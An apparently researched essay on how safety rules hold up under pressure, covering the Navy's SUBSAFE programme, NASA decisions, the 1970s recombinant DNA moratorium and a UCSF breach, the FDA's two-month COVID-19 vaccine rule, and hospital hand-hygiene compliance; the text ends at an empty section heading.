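The *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive after months of work in a shipyard. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, that the reactor had shut down, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface. The shipyard had checked 145 joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard, but it had left most of the thousands of others unchecked.

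Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, builders must produce records of the material, the work and the tests. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound doesn't count without these records. Inspectors who did not do the work check the records and the submarine before the Navy certifies it.

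From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which did not have full certification. A Navy official told Congress in 2003 that no certified submarine had been lost to a safety or maintenance problem, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, and this is still true.

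Simply comparing losses before and after SUBSAFE overstates what the programme achieved. Many of the submarines lost in the early years were small and primitive, and the Navy lost only three in the 18 years between the Second World War and SUBSAFE. One of those three was lost after battery explosions and another after colliding with a ship, and SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either. But it is designed to prevent flooding, and no certified submarine has sunk from flooding in more than 60 years.

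The *Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had postponed the submarine's full SUBSAFE work to get it back to sea sooner, and had limited how deep it could dive. Operational pressure had thus delayed a safety measure that the Navy had already adopted. A naval court could not establish the cause of the sinking, so it is not known whether the delay contributed. The main theories include a torpedo accident and a battery explosion, and the postponed work might not have prevented either.

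SUBSAFE has also had lapses. By the mid-1980s the Navy was worried about declining discipline, so it reviewed the whole programme and in 1985 created a separate office to check compliance. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, also faked strength and toughness results for submarine castings for about three decades, until 2017. SUBSAFE's system of documented proof depended on her honesty, and the Navy's audits had missed the fraud.

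### What NASA lacked

NASA knew about SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, before it lost *Columbia*. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) says a team examined the programme closely from July to December 2002. The team delivered its interim report on 20 December, 27 days before *Columbia*'s final launch.

The greatest difference was in who could grant an exception. A Navy manager responsible for a submarine's budget and delivery date cannot approve a departure from the SUBSAFE rules without the agreement of engineers in a separate chain of command, and may choose only among the options they find acceptable. At Marshall, Mulloy was responsible for getting the boosters ready, and he both imposed and waived the launch constraint.

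SUBSAFE also keeps exceptions rare enough to notice, because its narrow scope lets the Navy insist on full proof for everything it covers. By contrast, NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers by 2003 for Shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, so one more attracted little attention. The Navy audits shipyards and headquarters as well as individual submarines, which gives outsiders a regular chance to notice when standards are slipping. Employees attend annual training about the *Thresher*, which reminds them why the rules exist after decades without a similar loss.

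NASA could not simply have copied the Navy's approach. Engineers can single out the parts of a submarine that keep water out, but a failure almost anywhere on the Shuttle could be fatal. The Navy also builds many submarines of the same design and can keep one in port while others sail, whereas grounding the Shuttle stopped American human spaceflight.

Comparing the submarines with the Navy's surface ships is a fairer test of whether these arrangements matter, because both belong to the same service. In 2017 two destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Congressional auditors found that more than a third of the warfare certifications for cruisers and destroyers based there had expired. Commanders had kept sending the ships to sea because demand for them was high. The surface fleet also had certification rules, but none as strict as SUBSAFE for keeping ships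 with expired certifications in port.

### Starliner and the Artemis II heat shield

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its engineers a separate line of authority and a formal way to take disagreements to higher levels of management. Two later decisions show how these measures have worked under pressure.

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. On the way, helium leaked from its propulsion system and several thrusters failed. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the astronauts home. In August NASA decided to return it empty, although this embarrassed a major contractor and extended the astronauts' stay from about eight days to nine months. Starliner's safe landing in September does not show that the decision was a mistake.

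NASA had an easier choice in 2024 than in 1986 or 2003, because another company's capsule could bring the crew back. It was also less cautious about launching Starliner than about the return. Thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA launched the crew in 2024 knowing about one of the helium leaks.

NASA again had to decide how cautious to be after its Orion capsule first flew around the Moon, without a crew, in 2022. Charred material had broken away from the heat shield in more than 100 places. Engineers traced the damage to gas that had built up inside the material during re-entry. The next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four astronauts, and its heat shield was already on the capsule. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep that shield, change the path of re-entry to reduce the damage, and use an improved material on later missions.

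As it had with the O-rings, NASA accepted unexpected damage and put off a better design. But this time it had spent two years looking for the cause and had reproduced the damage on the ground. An independent review panel had agreed with its explanation, and NASA had changed the flight plan accordingly. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, objected that NASA still did not understand the material well enough to predict how it would behave. Another flight without a crew would have been the safest way to answer him, but it would have meant a long delay to a programme that was already years late.

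## Genetic engineering after the 1974 moratorium

NASA and the Navy tightened their safety rules after losing crews. In 1974, before anyone had been hurt, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put this DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can sometimes make the protein it encodes.

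### The Berg letter

In 1970 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the combination into bacteria. The monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents, and the bacteria belonged to a species that lives in the human gut. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a gene-splicing method that many more laboratories could use. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

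In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join genes from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, so the request applied to them too. The group admitted that it had few data on the danger and that some worthwhile research might never happen. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg explains that the group did not ask for a general halt because it did not think every experiment was dangerous.

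The request was not legally binding, like the voluntary commitments that AI companies made half a century later. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed it. Cook-Deegan says only that there are no known violations, which is the safer claim because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

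### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In February 1975 Berg's committee brought about 150 people to Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how the deferred work could resume. Sixty came from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted significant practical uses for the new methods, although there were none yet. The participants agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk.

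On the day the conference ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the draft statement as interim rules. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months. In June 1976, NIH issued its own guidelines, which combined two kinds of protection. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the official notice of their environmental assessment.

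- *Physical containment* keeps organisms inside the laboratory. It ran from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory.
- *Biological containment* makes an escape less dangerous. Researchers used weakened bacteria that would survive poorly outside, and DNA carriers that were unlikely to pass from one bacterium to another.

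The NIH guidelines required more protection for riskier experiments, and the NIH director had to certify a new carrier before anyone used it in work that required a certified one. NIH applied the guidelines to its own laboratories and those it funded, and expected others to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later did (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

### The uncertified plasmid

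By then several groups were trying to make bacteria produce insulin, which people with diabetes were getting from animals. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) follows three of them. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a small company that Boyer had co-founded.

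In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, planned to clone the rat insulin gene using pBR322, a *plasmid* (a small ring of DNA) that carries a gene into bacteria. The NIH committee had provisionally approved pBR322, but the director had not certified it. News of the approval reached UCSF by telephone, and Ullrich apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. A colleague working on growth hormone made the same mistake.

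The researchers learned on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining their existing ones until at least 3 March, by which time Ullrich had confirmed that he had the gene. Rutter then telephoned NIH's deputy director, and later testified that he had wanted to convey the fact without creating "a need to disclose" it formally. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

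NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the team submitted a paper in which it said it had used pMB9, and in May it held a press conference without mentioning the breach. Tests that month showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July. The breach had therefore put nobody at risk. To follow the rules, the team would have had to wait three months for pMB9 while Harvard worked on the same problem.

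NIH's office for recombinant DNA learned of the breach in September, when Nicholas Wade of *Science* called to ask about it. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under the guidelines when a Harvard group was taking much longer. In November a Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

In 1995, in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, a federal judge found that the researchers had kept purified DNA from the pBR322 work and had published results derived from it. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all of it, but the judge did not believe them. He also found that Rutter "was not candid" when he told the senators that commercial interests had played no part. Four days before Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, Goodman had discussed the problem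 with Genentech and written in his notes, "Lay low. Not approved." The judge refused to let the university enforce its patent, but an appeals court later reversed that part of his decision.

The breach began as a misunderstanding, but the researchers continued after they knew they were breaking the rules. They had reason to keep quiet, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the research that spring. Cook-Deegan thinks news of a violation then might have led to a stricter law.

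### Ways around the strictest requirement

The race became harder when the groups turned from rat genes to human ones. The guidelines required P4 containment for cloning natural human DNA, but did not cover a gene built from chemicals. Stern writes that only military germ-warfare laboratories had adequate facilities and that researchers could rarely get into one.

| Group in 1978 | Human gene | Where it worked | Result |
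|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Natural | P4 laboratory at Porton Down, England | Failed after a month |
| UCSF's Ullrich, funded by Lilly | Natural | Lilly site in France | Failed |
| Genentech | Synthetic | Leased warehouse near San Francisco | Human insulin in August |

In DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert remembers flying to England with a complete laboratory in a kit. His team changed clothes and showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case of an alarm. His account suggests that he was looking for somewhere he could comply, though The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the team went because British rules were less strict. Ullrich's trip to France looks more like a search for easier rules, since Stern describes the French containment requirements as slightly more lax.

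Both failures came from contamination, not directly from the precautions. Dried rat DNA had contaminated the Harvard samples, so the team isolated the rat insulin gene again. Ullrich's materials became contaminated during the journey. But the safety requirement had forced both groups to work far from home with limited time and supplies.

Genentech broke no rule by using a synthetic gene, and the exemption was reasonable. A gene assembled from chemicals contains only the sequence its makers choose, whereas natural human DNA might carry an unknown virus. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist working with Genentech, had also cut the time to build a gene from years to weeks. The university groups preferred natural genes because they wanted to study how cells control them. The guidelines therefore gave an advantage to the competitor that cared most about the product, without making anyone less safe.

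### Companies beyond the reach of the rules

No federal law required companies using their own money to follow the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA within a few years, but none became law. Some cities and states made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, stopped the research for several months while a citizens' committee reviewed its safety.

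Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes industrial scientists as welcoming the safety provisions. One company was waiting to do experiments with mammalian DNA because it lacked the required P4 facilities. A firm that ignored the rules would have given Congress a reason to write harsher ones, and many firms depended on university scientists who needed NIH grants.

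The evidence on companies is thinner than the evidence on universities, because companies had less obligation to report what they did. The rules also lagged behind the industry. Johnson notes that work on commercial human insulin began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production.

### Why most scientists complied

Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the guidelines for federally funded research. One was by Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980. His university's review committee had not approved the treatment, and he had told the patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Two known violations are few for such a competitive field, though others may have gone unnoticed.

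The field was small, and its members watched one another. Rumours about Cline spread among blood specialists, and a newspaper published the story within three months. But this informal scrutiny was a poor substitute for inspection, since the UCSF breach took six months to become public and the judge's findings about the DNA depended on laboratory notebooks and private letters disclosed in the lawsuit.

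NIH could also withdraw funding. Cline lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School thought the dangers were "imaginary", but people in his laboratory said that he followed the guidelines anyway. NIH stopped funding his recombinant DNA work for five months because it did not have one of his required documents on file. The threat of losing funding cannot explain the voluntary pause, which came before the rules, or the behaviour of companies without grants. Penalties were also not certain, since UCSF escaped one.

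The safety measures did little to hold back research, which better explains why scientists followed them. Most biologists could continue their work under the Berg letter, and Stern notes that methods of reading and building DNA improved considerably during the pause. Waiting became a serious disadvantage only when a delay of weeks could decide who cloned a valuable gene first. One of the two known violations happened in that situation, and the other involved the chance to be the first to treat a patient with gene therapy.

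Scientists could also expect the rules to become less burdensome. NIH began relaxing them at the end of the 1970s, as tests and experience showed no sign of the feared harm. NASA also relaxed its standards when nothing terrible happened, but its evidence was largely that Shuttles had come home safely, while the biologists had tested whether their weakened bacteria and plasmids were dangerous. Cook-Deegan believes that more burdensome or less flexible guidelines would have led to more violations. Relaxing the rules removed much of the temptation to cheat in later years, though it cannot explain why scientists complied in 1974.

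Finally, scientists wanted to keep Congress from regulating their laboratories, and obeying the guidelines was their best argument against a law. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, believed that colleagues who disliked his committee would dislike legislation even more. A former president of the American Society for Microbiology led the lobbying against it.

### The critics of Asilomar

That wish for independence is the basis of the main criticism of Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright later argued that the organisers had turned a question about how society should use a powerful technology into a technical one about containment. Only biologists were qualified to answer the technical question, so they kept control of the decision.

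The guest list supports the critics, since most of those invited were molecular biologists. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. However, they let reporters watch, and NIH later added non-scientists to its advisory committee and held its meetings in public. Cook-Deegan adds that rigid laws would have been a serious mistake, because the research proved very useful and the feared hazards turned out not to be substantial. But nobody could have known that in 1975, and his argument does not answer the complaint about who should have decided.

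The narrow agenda probably helped compliance. A few hundred specialists could agree on air filters and weakened bacteria much more easily than on what genetic engineering should be used for. The narrow agenda also meant that the agreement did nothing about people who wanted to make dangerous organisms on purpose.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was a party from the start, but its government had already set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation making medicines and vaccines, to conceal a new weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, had persuaded officials that the country needed the new genetic methods for military use. At its height, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people.

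The outside world learned most of the details from two senior scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. They described efforts to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Giving bacteria new resistance was one of the two things the Berg letter had asked scientists not to do. Defectors can exaggerate, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an illegal weapons programme.

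None of the pressures that kept American biologists within the guidelines applied at Biopreparat. Its scientists worked in secret, so rivals could not notice a breach, and the state that paid them wanted the forbidden work done. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, which might have tested the suspicion, which Alibek said he and his colleagues had held, that the United States was cheating too. Containment did not prevent the work either, because a laboratory can protect its own staff while it develops a weapon.

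### Mirror-image bacteria

A newer call for restraint concerns *mirror life*, which nobody can yet build. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars for DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then cause severe infections and spread beyond control. The bacteria would begin at a disadvantage because they could use fewer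 of the nutrients around them. British science advisers noted that the bacteria's reversed structure might also make it harder for them to infect normal cells, according to kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

The group thought in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone" agrees it should not be created, as quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). How to prevent it is still unsettled. Scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and limiting work aimed at a complete organism, while allowing the mirror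 molecules that might make longer-lasting drugs.

Scientists currently give up little through this restraint, because they could not build the organism anyway and can continue most of the useful research. The restraint will become harder to sustain as the remaining steps become easier. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a strategy by the research organisation RAND, notes that some laboratories have already said they aim to make a mirror cell. Others might try because they reject the warnings, trust their containment or hope to make a weapon they can control.

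Biologists in the 1970s could resume work cautiously and adjust the rules as they learned. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that this approach would fail for mirror organisms, because containment might become impossible once a viable one existed. Its strategy, published in July 2026, aims to prevent anyone from creating one. No single funder can do that, so RAND wants the United States to seek agreement first with China and other major scientific powers, and to share its research and risk assessments openly, because secrecy or an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition the strategy is meant to avoid.

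## COVID-19 vaccine trials before the 2020 US election

Biologists gave up little by obeying the recombinant DNA rules. In 2020, by contrast, people were dying of COVID-19 while companies tested vaccines, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes vaccines, kept a safety requirement that made authorization before the election impossible.

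### The two-month rule

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases, each with more people than the last. In phase 3 of the COVID-19 trials, tens of thousands of volunteers received either a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers compared how many in each group fell ill. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine. In an emergency, it can issue an *emergency use authorization* sooner if it finds that the benefits outweigh the risks.

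In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the FDA asked for phase 3 data in which at least half of the volunteers had been followed for at least two months after their last dose. It also expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. It wanted about five severe cases in the placebo group to check whether vaccination made the disease worse.

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained why the agency chose two months of follow-up. Side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. It also gives a first sign of whether protection fades once the body's early antibodies decline. The rule was already a compromise, since the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data and some of the FDA's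 outside advisers worried that two months was too short, according to FDA slides (2020).

Following participants for longer reveals side effects that are slow to appear, but only a larger trial can reveal very rare ones. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people.

| True rate of a side effect | Chance of at least one case among 22,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
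| 1 in 100,000 | 20% |

AstraZeneca's vaccine shows that even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. In 2021 doctors linked the vaccine to a rare and sometimes fatal clotting syndrome, and several European countries restricted its use. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* reports that none of the 21,634 people who received it in the company's American-led trial developed the syndrome, even though half of them had been in the trial for almost eight months. Because trials have this limit, the FDA also asked companies for a plan to keep monitoring people after authorization.

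### Why the rule ruled out 3 November

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, who were among the leading vaccine developers, began their phase 3 trial in late July, with two doses three weeks apart. For half of the volunteers to be two months past their second dose on election day, they would have needed their first dose by about 14 August, less than three weeks into the trial, and their second by about 4 September. TribLIVE, a Pennsylvania news site, reported that the trial did not enrol 30,000 people until the third week of September, and Pfizer was by then aiming for 44,000. The FDA would also need time to review the data.

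Trump had been raising hopes of an earlier date. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel that investigated the government's response, quotes him telling supporters that a vaccine would come "maybe before a special date". His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, asked the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to shorten the timetable as much as possible. Hahn also recalled that Trump wanted vaccines quickly to save lives, which was a good reason to hurry regardless of the election.

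### The manufacturers' pledge

On 8 September, the chief executives of nine companies developing vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply for authorization only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study" (Dyer, 2020, *Covid-19*). They hoped to raise public confidence, according to TribLIVE's *Companies working on coronavirus vaccines pledge to put science above politics*. A company would have gained little by being first with a vaccine that people refused to take. Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, because the government had already protected manufacturers from most claims.

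The pledge did not mention two months of follow-up, so a company could have kept it and still applied earlier than the FDA wanted. But it gave each company reason to expect that the other eight would not apply on weaker evidence, which reduced the commercial risk of waiting. The heads of AI companies have since made joint statements too, but the vaccine makers also had a regulator that could reject an application from any company that broke the pledge.

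### The dispute over the guidance

The FDA had told companies informally during the summer, while they were designing their trials, that it would want two months of follow-up on participants. In September it sent the formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. Officials in both objected to the follow-up period. On 23 September, according to press reports cited by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, White House chief of staff Mark Meadows told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn that the White House would not approve the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. Trump called the guidance "a political move" that evening.

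Hahn refused to change the guidance. He told the panel that any change would reach the press and further reduce confidence in the vaccines. On 6 October, with the guidance still not approved, the FDA published the two-month standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming out but did not ask permission. Meadows phoned later that day to say that the formal guidance was approved, and Trump called it "another political hit job".

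Two unnamed administration officials gave a different account in KUNC (2020), saying that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. The House panel had a Democratic majority and published its findings shortly before the 2022 elections, but its main witness was a Trump appointee, and messages sent at the time support much of what he said.

The White House could delay the FDA's guidance, but the delay did not lower the standard for authorization. The guidance was not legally binding, and it described evidence that FDA scientists would look for whether or not it was published. To get a vaccine authorized sooner, the White House would have had to overrule those scientists in public, shortly before their advisers met in an open session. The industry also wanted clear standards, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2020), so no large group of companies was asking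 for an exception.

The FDA had resisted political pressure less in August, when it was considering plasma from recovered patients as a treatment. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak, and Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The FDA authorized plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. Hahn claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had seriously misread the data, and he apologised the next day. The authorization was not purely political, since the FDA had asked for more analysis before deciding. But the FDA had not published a numerical standard for plasma like the two months of follow-up for vaccines, so outsiders could not easily tell how much political pressure had influenced its decision.

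### Results and authorization

Pfizer originally planned to analyze its results once 32 volunteers had caught COVID-19. After talks with the FDA, it dropped that analysis and planned one at 62 cases. By the time the new plan was final, 94 volunteers had caught it, according to a report reproduced by NATAP. On 9 November, with 43,538 people enrolled, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective (Fortune, 2020). The final count was 162 cases in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which was about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 95% of cases. Moderna announced a preliminary figure of 94.5% for its own vaccine, based on 95 cases.

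Trump accused Pfizer of holding back the news until after the election. In March 2025, The Edge Malaysia's *US prosecutors probe tip about timing of Pfizer's Covid vaccine* (2025) reported that federal prosecutors were examining a similar claim, which the rival company GSK attributed to Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist. Dormitzer denied it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pfizer allegedly delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020 election*. In June 2025, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) ordered him to provide evidence. The claim remains unproven. A Pfizer executive did say in 2020 that the company had stopped testing stored samples in late October, during its talks with the FDA, and resumed the day after the election. Faster testing might have produced the good news sooner, but Pfizer would still have lacked two months of safety data on 3 November.

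Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November, 11 days after announcing its first results. The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December, and Hahn told Meadows that evening that the agency would authorize the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded the vaccine on Twitter, and Meadows reportedly threatened Hahn's job if the authorization did not come that day. The FDA issued it that day. The trial had already met the standard, so this last pressure could have sped up the authorization by hours at most.

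### Where the time was saved

Vaccines often take ten years or more to develop, partly because companies avoid spending on one step until the previous one has succeeded. In 2020 they overlapped trial phases, and factories began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer and BioNTech expected to have 50 million doses that year.

Making doses early does not increase the danger to recipients, but it can waste a lot of money. If production costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 30% chance of success, a company that starts early would waste an average of $350 million. Few companies would accept that for several vaccines at once, so governments took on much of the risk. The United States committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and doses. It also promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, whose vaccine it never authorized. Pfizer declined American development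 money, but the government ordered 100 million doses from it for $1.95 billion, payable on delivery if the FDA allowed the vaccine.

Public money therefore paid for much of the speed that a company might otherwise have sought by testing less. But some of the speed came from accepting two months of follow-up instead of six, which moved some of the safety checks to after the public had begun using the vaccine. Most of the large American trials were designed to follow people for two years, as *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes, but after authorization, volunteers in the placebo groups could get the vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that this made a long-term comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers impossible.

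### Sputnik V and the swine flu vaccine of 1976

Russia, by contrast, registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020 after trials in 76 people, making it the first COVID-19 vaccine registered by any country. Its safety and efficacy still needed checking, according to *Self‐Reported Adverse Events Following COVID‐19 Vaccination Among Medical Sciences Students*. The large trial began a few weeks later and eventually found an efficacy of 91.6%. Russia's gamble therefore seems to have succeeded medically, although nobody could have known in August that it would. In a Levada Center poll in February 2021, however, 62% of Russians said they were unwilling to take Sputnik V. Early registration may be one reason, but many Russians distrusted vaccines and officials anyway.

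The United States had rushed a vaccine in an earlier election year. After a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in February 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the government liable for injuries. The expected epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December after some of the roughly 45 million people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. There was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

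The two-month rule would probably not have caught this side effect, because a trial as large as Pfizer's would have had only a one in five chance of including even one case. The more serious mistake in 1976 was to commit to vaccinating everyone before knowing whether the flu would spread, when officials could have stored the vaccine and waited. By late 2020 COVID-19 was already known to be spreading, so the case for haste was much stronger than in 1976.

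### The price of waiting

The number of lives lost to a week's delay depends on who would have received the first doses. In December 2020, COVID-19 was killing about 5,000 of America's roughly 1.2 million nursing home residents each week. Protecting a million of them one week sooner could have saved about 4,000 lives. Giving three million doses to adults of average risk a week sooner would have saved only about 200. These are rough upper limits, since they assume complete protection and immediate delivery. The United States had given only about three million doses by the end of December, far fewer than it had distributed.

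Once Pfizer had its first results, the rule delayed its application by at most 11 days. Based on the nursing home figures, that delay could have led to about 6,000 deaths. The number would be higher if a looser standard had let Pfizer apply in October. The FDA's review then took three weeks, and Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days before the United States did.

Critics of the rule can also object that it treated everyone alike. A nursing home resident had about a 400 in 100,000 chance of dying of COVID-19 in one week of December. That risk far outweighed the risk of a side effect as rare as the one in 1976. A healthy 25-year-old had much less to gain from an early dose. The FDA could have authorized the vaccine for the oldest people first and waited for more data before authorizing it for everyone else.

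Krause and Gruber had already warned that cutting short the two months of follow-up could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization. If one adult in 100 had refused the vaccine because the FDA seemed to have given in, about 2.5 million more people would have gone unprotected. If each of them had a one in 500 chance of dying of COVID-19 over the next year, about 5,000 would have died, which is close to the upper estimate for the 11 days.

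The danger to public trust was real, but nobody knows how much the rule helped. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% in late November, but by then people had heard that the vaccines were more than 90% effective. Protecting trust was a good reason not to give in to a president weeks before an election, but a weaker reason to make nursing home residents wait after the election, once the vaccine had been shown to work.

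## Measured compliance in hospitals and workplaces

The FDA kept to its two-month rule in 2020, but one decision cannot show how often people follow safety rules under pressure. Hospitals and workplaces provide better data because their staff are supposed to take the same precautions many times a day and leave records whether or not anything goes wrong. Researchers can therefore measure how much compliance changes when people are tired, when money is short or when an inspector visits.

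### Hand washing over a hospital shift

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have done so. Badges tracked their movements, and sensors recorded each use of the soap and sanitiser dispensers. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary from a federal health agency, reports that average compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour to 35% in the last, a relative drop of nearly a fifth.

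Hand-washing compliance fell faster on busier shifts and recovered more after longer breaks between shifts. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* explains that hand washing is a "secondary task", which tired people neglect because they save their attention for the main job.

Dai and colleagues did not assign shifts or workloads at random, so other changes during the day may account for part of the fall. Their sensors recorded dispenser use but not how well people cleaned their hands. The data came from a company that sells the monitoring system, and its customers may not be typical hospitals. The researchers also estimated that raising compliance by 8.7 points everywhere could prevent up to 70,000 American deaths, but this figure is much less certain because it relies on infection rates from Swiss hospitals.

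Workload may reduce hand hygiene only beyond a certain point. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, which covers 42,349 occasions that called for hand cleaning, found that compliance held steady until staff faced about 30 such occasions an hour, or one every two minutes, and then dropped. At that pace, it may be nearly impossible to comply every time, and telling staff to try harder would do little good.

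Staff also take more care when the precaution protects them. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, observers in four intensive care units recorded 61.7% compliance when washing protected the caregiver and 42.5% when it protected the patient. The sample was only 712 opportunities to wash, and staff may wash more after touching a patient simply because their hands feel dirtier. Still, the pattern resembles the Trinity test, where the Army took more care to protect its own people than to protect the ranchers downwind.

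### Compliance when nobody is watching

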